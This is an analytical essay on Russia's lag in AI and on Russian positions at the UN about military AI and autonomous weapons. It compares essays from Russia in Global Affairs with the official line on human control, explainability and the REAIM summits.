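In September 2026, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, and Yandex's head of AI development, Alexander Krainov, acknowledged that Russia was behind China and the United States in AI (Business FM's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США*).

Chips are the most obvious problem. Russia's best-known supercomputers date from before the main wave of sanctions and run on Nvidia's A100 and V100 chips, which are several generations old. The strongest of them, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has dropped out of the world's top hundred. Huxiu's *俄罗斯AI生态悄然演进* (2026) puts Russian mass production at 90 to 180 nanometres, a rough measure of how finely a factory can make circuits. Smaller is better, and 90 was the state of the art around 2004. At the November conference, Putin called electricity shortages, the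 power grid and components "bottlenecks", Reuters reported.

The war has since damaged some of Russia's computing power. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit Yandex and Sber data centres that accounted for about 11% of the country's capacity, and full repairs may take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). All three of Yandex's supercomputers were in two of the centres attacked. Ukraine had moved its critical data abroad after the invasion, but Russia had spent a decade pressing companies to keep everything in the country. This policy protected Russian data from foreign governments and companies but left it within range of drones. A new decree lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree, so the government seems to have accepted some dependence on other countries.

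The third shortage is of people. Russia still trains excellent mathematicians, but many of the best leave for higher pay in America and Britain. Kuzminov and Kruchinskaia wrote on a related subject in *Пережить невиданные ИИ-перемены* (2026), published in the journal's Russian edition, Россия в глобальной политике. The paper's keywords include human capital, schools of scientific thought, generative AI and Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of work such as teaching to become relatively expensive as productivity rises elsewhere.

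Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, thinks the underlying causes of Russia's weakness in AI are weak property rights, courts that lack independence and a lack of political competition. He points out that the most successful Russian-founded technology companies now operate elsewhere. Yandex's founder set up one of them, Nebius, in the Netherlands, and it sells AI computing power to Microsoft in a multi-billion-dollar deal. Kiselev calls GigaChat a niche product, sold in Russia and especially to the state.

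Kiselev explains persuasively why companies leave. His claim that technology must stagnate in countries where a small circle holds all the power is less convincing, because China is such a country and he names its DeepSeek, along with ChatGPT, as an AI that is changing the world economy. Bad institutions probably hurt Russia more than China because Russia also lacks China's huge market, factories and money.

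### Is it enough for defence?

Pomozova and Litvak answer much of this well. They grant that Russia is short of staff, software, hardware and computing power, but argue that its mathematical training is strong and that state institutions and associated private companies can concentrate its resources, which are "probably still adequate" for critical defence and security research. They add that qualitative studies rate Russian specialists more highly than the indexes do, especially in military projects.

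Many military uses of AI don't need a frontier model. Software that recognises a tank through a drone's camera has to run on a small, cheap chip, and a good team can train it on far less hardware than a leading chatbot requires. A government can also pay for such work whether or not it will ever make a profit. Indukaev (2021) found in *Russia's quest for digital competitiveness* that Russian partnerships between the state and private technology firms could benefit both, although the state has the upper hand. His example was NtechLab, a Moscow company known for face recognition.

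The authors' own comparison with Samsung is less helpful. They say the state-private model worked there, but Samsung grew by selling worldwide and buying the best foreign equipment, and sanctions make both very hard for a Russian company.

They also don't say which research is critical or how much computing it takes, so "adequate" is hard to check. The claim may hold for drones but not for cyberwarfare, where a country with weaker models could be slower to find security flaws in its own systems. If Baluyevsky and Pukhov are right that computing power will determine countries' strength, even the minimal task of 2021 will get harder for Russia every year that it can't buy or make modern chips.

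## How closely do its AI essays follow the Russian government's line?

The essays follow the government's line on who is to blame for the rivalry in new weapons, and largely on why Russia should be wary of rules that others have written. On narrower questions, such as whether people need to understand how a military AI reaches its answers, some contradict what Russian diplomats tell the UN. None of the authors openly attacks Russian policy. The journal has printed much sharper criticism on a more dangerous subject, the war in Ukraine, so editorial caution is probably not the only reason the AI essays are so mild.

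### What Russia tells the UN

Russia sent the UN a paper on lethal autonomous weapons in 2024 and one on military AI in general in 2025. A third, from 2026, covers where and how states should discuss the subject. The three papers share much of their wording.

The main claim is that existing law is enough. In 2025 the Russian Federation wrote that it saw no "convincing reasons" for new bans or restrictions on weapons that use AI, or for changing international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. It also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be legal, but they can choose how and needn't publish the result.

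Russia accepts that humans should control these weapons. It says a human operator must be able to change what the weapon is doing or switch it off, but would allow an "upper-level control system" to do this instead. It wants each state to choose its own methods of control. The methods it lists include limiting the types of target and the area and time of operation, testing the weapon in realistic conditions, and training the people who use it. Russia places responsibility on the official who orders the weapon's use.

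But Russia doesn't want states to discuss "meaningful human control", the phrase many governments use for a stricter standard, or "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". It says such terms have no basis in law and politicise the talks. Yet the first method on its own list is "increased reliability and fault tolerance". Russia probably objects only to other countries judging whether its weapons are reliable.

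Russia also defines lethal autonomous weapons narrowly. In 2024 it proposed to count only "fully autonomous" unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that work without any involvement of an operator. A loitering munition that picks out a tank by itself and dives onto it is a lethal autonomous weapon by the usual definition. Under Russia's definition it arguably wouldn't count, because it blows itself up and so could be classed as ordnance. Russia wants no special category for the highly automated systems that armies already have. It opposes even a ban based on its own definition, which would affect few existing weapons.

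Russia argues that AI weapons can protect civilians because they aim better and make fewer mistakes. It lists the operator's "moral, religious, ethical attitudes" among the causes of harm that these weapons can reduce. Hatred can lead a soldier to kill civilians, but morals may also lead him to refuse an unlawful order, and a machine has no morals that would make it refuse.

In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako looks at the evidence from Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120% rise in casualties from 2024. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets the operator steer or call off the attack even when the enemy jams radio signals. These drones meet Russia's standard of human control very well, yet Russian forces have used them to hunt civilians. Since people fly them, the figures provide little evidence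 of how a fully autonomous weapon would behave, but they suggest that accuracy and control protect civilians only when the operator wants to spare them.

The Russian government prefers to have these issues discussed by a group of government experts that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In its 2026 paper for informal UN consultations, the government also recommended the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all member states. Russia opposed a new working group, partly because the UN is short of money, and rejected "arbitrary" international oversight and "discriminatory" export controls.

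Russia is most hostile to the summits on "responsible" military AI, known as REAIM, which Western countries organise. It calls them destructive and argues that a few countries would decide whose use of AI is responsible, writing the standards to suit themselves and hold back "undesirable" states.

Russia shares this position with the United States, according to Mako, who groups both among the "traditionalists". These states think that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that moving the talks elsewhere would fragment them.

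### Where the essays agree with the government

Stefanovich comes closest to the official account of the arms race. He cites Putin's 2018 address to parliament for his claim that American missile defences led Russia to build new nuclear delivery systems. He also expected the Trump administration to pursue outright "superiority" over other countries. Russia is less direct in its UN papers, where it complains only of "Western States" or "a certain group of countries".

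Stefanovich also shares the government's dislike of "meaningful human control", at least when Americans ask for it in nuclear command. The UN papers don't mention nuclear weapons, so the best evidence of the official position on them is Russia's 2025 vote against the General Assembly's call for human control. His complaint about American hypocrisy is consistent with that vote, though he doesn't say Russia should reject promises of human control.

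Pomozova and Litvak agree more with the government on national interests. They expect the leading countries to write ethical standards that suit themselves, "not troubling themselves with voluntary restrictions". This is a prediction rather than advice, but it gives Russia a reason not to restrain itself first. They also report, without objecting, Putin's reply to calls for a moratorium on the most advanced AI. He said nobody can prohibit technological development and that Russia should become one of the best places in the world for it.

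An independent scholar could hold any of these views, so agreement alone doesn't show that an author is deferring to the government. An author and the government may also want the same thing for different reasons. Stefanovich and Russia's diplomats, for example, would both like an agreed vocabulary for military AI. The diplomats say it would be premature to discuss restrictions without one, a position that could postpone the discussion for years. Stefanovich wants a glossary so that unofficial talks can make progress while the official ones are stuck.

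### Where they depart from it

Pomozova and Litvak's best-known departure from the government's line is their claim that Russia is far behind in AI. It is also their least daring, because the heads of Russia's AI industry say the same, and Putin himself has complained about bottlenecks in electricity and components. Calling Russia's ethical regulation "unimpressive" is bolder, because the government is responsible for it. They also write that Russia, like the United States and Europe, stresses superiority in AI, while China at least talks about the common good, a contrast a Russian diplomat would be unlikely to draw.

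Some less obvious departures go further:

- **The summits.** Pomozova and Litvak cite the first REAIM summit, which the Netherlands hosted in 2023 with about 100 countries represented, as a sign that international cooperation has begun. Stefanovich thinks the American initiative on responsible military AI may do as a first step. Russia rejects the whole idea of "responsible" use.
- **Explainability.** Pomozova and Litvak write that AI can't be safe until someone solves the "black box" problem, which is that people can't see how a system reaches its results. Until then, they say, nobody can guarantee that a military AI will obey its commanders. Russia wants to keep explainability out of the talks.
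- **Responsibility.** Stefanovich worries that AI blurs human responsibility for using lethal weapons. Russia says the official who gives the order is responsible, and sees no difficulty.
- **Decision support.** Russia lists giving priority to AI that collects and processes information for commanders as a way to reduce risk. Karasev and Stefanovich also see benefits in such software, but Karasev warns that corrupted data could mislead the people who decide on a nuclear launch.

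The disagreement about explainability seems the most important, because it affects what an army should do before it deploys a system. If Pomozova and Litvak are right, Russia's other safeguards are weaker than they look. Testing can show that a system usually works, but without knowing why, engineers can't be sure what it will do in a situation they haven't tested, and an off switch helps only if the operator notices the problem in time.

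Russia could do what Stefanovich asks on transparency without changing its declared policy, but it hasn't offered to. The 2026 paper lists transparency and confidence-building among the subjects that states could discuss, provided that they share information voluntarily. Stefanovich doesn't ask for compulsory disclosure either, though he is more specific about what states should reveal.

The essays are also in some tension with the government's line on small groups of countries. Russia objects to "formats with limited membership" that write rules for everybody else. Karasev expected like-minded states to agree on rules among themselves first, and Pomozova and Litvak want "ethical coalitions" of countries with similar values, though Moscow would probably object less to a coalition that it led.

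The authors may not have known they were contradicting anyone. Stefanovich's article appeared in the first issue of 2025 and Pomozova and Litvak's in the second, so they probably wrote before Russia sent its 2025 paper to the UN. By then Russia had rejected "meaningful human control" and new "rules of behaviour" for autonomous weapons, but its attack on "responsible" AI isn't in the 2024 paper.

### What the authors' jobs show

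Four people wrote the articles compared here, and all of them work for the state in some way. Karasev and Stefanovich are at IMEMO, Pomozova is at the Russian State University for the Humanities, and Litvak is at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university. Stefanovich's grant came from the Russian Science Foundation, a state fund.

These ties give the authors something to lose, but they don't show that an official read the articles or told anybody what to write. Most Russian academics work for state institutions, so a state salary doesn't show whether an author is loyal or critical. If employers dictated opinions, one would expect Litvak to be the most careful of the four, but he co-wrote the line about "unimpressive" regulation and the friendly mention of a summit that his employer's diplomats condemn. The grant may have affected Stefanovich's choice of subject more than his conclusions.

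Caution may affect what authors leave out more than what they write. Stefanovich chose an Israeli example of people deferring to software, although his own country was fighting a war in which drones were widely used. Readers can't tell from the article whether he was being cautious or had better public information about Israel.

### What outside scholars found

The most direct study of the journal's slant is about the war rather than AI. In *Sytuacja Rosji w opiniach geopolityków rosyjskich*, Szul (2023), of the University of Warsaw, compared what authors living in Russia wrote about the war, Russian society and the world order in six issues of the Russian edition, from May–June 2022 to March–April 2023. He concluded that these authors are not in opposition and that some sit on the state's highest advisory bodies, but he didn't consider them, as a group, a propaganda mouthpiece.

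Szul's examples support his claim. The historian Alexei Miller argued that Russia had gone to war to save the illusion of unity between Russians and Ukrainians, and according to Szul he explicitly blamed Putin for the hatred of Russia that followed. Lukyanov, the editor, wrote that people all over the world sympathised with a country attacked by a much stronger neighbour, and that the slogans Moscow offered them were easy to pick apart. Another author, Girinsky, wrote that outside official speeches the state's "traditional values" often meet with an ironic smile. Pomozova and Litvak write nothing nearly as critical about Russian AI policy.

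Other authors enthusiastically repeated the official story, including two who compared the invasion to the Soviet war against Nazi Germany. Szul also noticed that from November 2022 the journal moved away from the war towards general subjects such as the world order, and that calls for a more liberal Russia were fading by the autumn.

Szul chose and interpreted the articles himself and didn't count how many took each view, so his study shows that critical articles existed but not how common they were. It covers the Russian edition up to spring 2023, so it doesn't include the 2025 AI articles, which appeared in the English edition.

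Two other studies deal with AI but use the journal as only one of many sources. For *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) collected Russian and Chinese writing on military AI from January 2014 to October 2024. Their Russian material came mostly from military periodicals, but also from foreign-policy journals, official documents and news. They sorted the references to AI into themes, then reduced these to seven "core assumptions" for Russia and six for China.

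The Russian assumptions are that AI will:

1. improve command and control
2. fill the battlefield with robots
3. offer a cheap way to offset a stronger enemy
4. help win the contest for information
5. transform military power
6. affect strategic stability
7. help decide whether Russia remains a sovereign great power

Puranen and Kukkola cite at least four articles from *Russia in Global Affairs*, including the 2021 essay on technology platforms by Bezrukov and his colleagues. They use that essay and a presidential decree as evidence for the seventh assumption. The journal's views on sovereignty are therefore similar to the state's. Puranen and Kukkola also found that Russians tend to see AI as more of a threat than an opportunity, while the Chinese see a chance to leap ahead. This fits the worried tone of Karasev and Stefanovich.

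But searching for shared assumptions tends to turn up agreement. Two authors who think AI matters for strategic stability share an assumption even if one wants more transparency and the other wants none. Puranen and Kukkola themselves warn that Russian military scholars don't always think like the defence ministry, which kept planning for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence while scholars wrote about winning through information.

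*The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It* (Nadibaidze and Miotto, 2023) compares how Americans and Russians talk about AI and nuclear stability. Its sources include presidential speeches, ministers' remarks, strategy documents and expert writing, including at least two articles from the journal on strategic stability in general. Nadibaidze and Miotto think AI's effect depends on how governments understand it as well as on what the technology can do. Stefanovich similarly writes that a rival's fears help determine whether a weapon is destabilising. This part of his argument is therefore not unique to Moscow, even if he applies it more generously to Russian weapons.

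### How far can an author go?

Around the time of the launch, Karaganov told the newspaper *Izvestia* that his journal could express a wider range of ideas than *International Affairs*, the foreign ministry's journal, because it had no ties to the government. That reason is hard to accept now that a state university is one of the founders and the foreign minister sits on the board, though the journal may still express a wider range of ideas. None of the three studies compares the two journals, but Karaganov's writing on nuclear weapons is a useful test of his claim.

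Szul reports that in autumn 2022 Karaganov wrote in the journal that Russia should be ready for a long military operation that might escalate as far as a limited nuclear war. In June 2023 he went further, arguing in "A Difficult but Necessary Decision" that Russia might have to use nuclear weapons against European countries to make the West back down. Lukyanov and Ivan Timofeev, director of RIAC, published rebuttals within weeks. That October, at the Valdai Discussion Club, Karaganov asked Putin about lowering the threshold for nuclear use, and Putin replied that he saw no need to change the doctrine.

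Karaganov, the journal's founder, publicly pressed for a policy that Putin turned down, and the journal's editor publicly disagreed with Karaganov. Both kept their positions. A ministry would not allow this from the people running its newsletter. In November 2024, however, Putin approved a new doctrine that widened the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Karaganov may have influenced the change or guessed where policy was heading. He may also have been floating one of the "trial balloons" that the editor of the English edition talked about in 2002.

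The episode mainly shows that an author can be more hawkish than the Kremlin, which is probably safer than being more dovish, especially for someone as well connected as Karaganov. Miller and Lukyanov show that dovish criticism was possible in 2022, but the room for it seems to have shrunk. In the same autumn 2022 article, Karaganov demanded the "nationalisation" of Russia's intellectuals, who he thought were too attached to Western ideas. According to Szul, he was pleased that the government's most radical opponents had emigrated and that the rest were afraid of losing their place in the establishment.

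An author who reads that from the chairman of the editorial board has good reason to be careful. Still, explainability and UN summits are much safer subjects than the war or nuclear weapons. Contributors writing on AI could probably have criticised Russian diplomacy more openly than they did, and they may simply have agreed with most of it.
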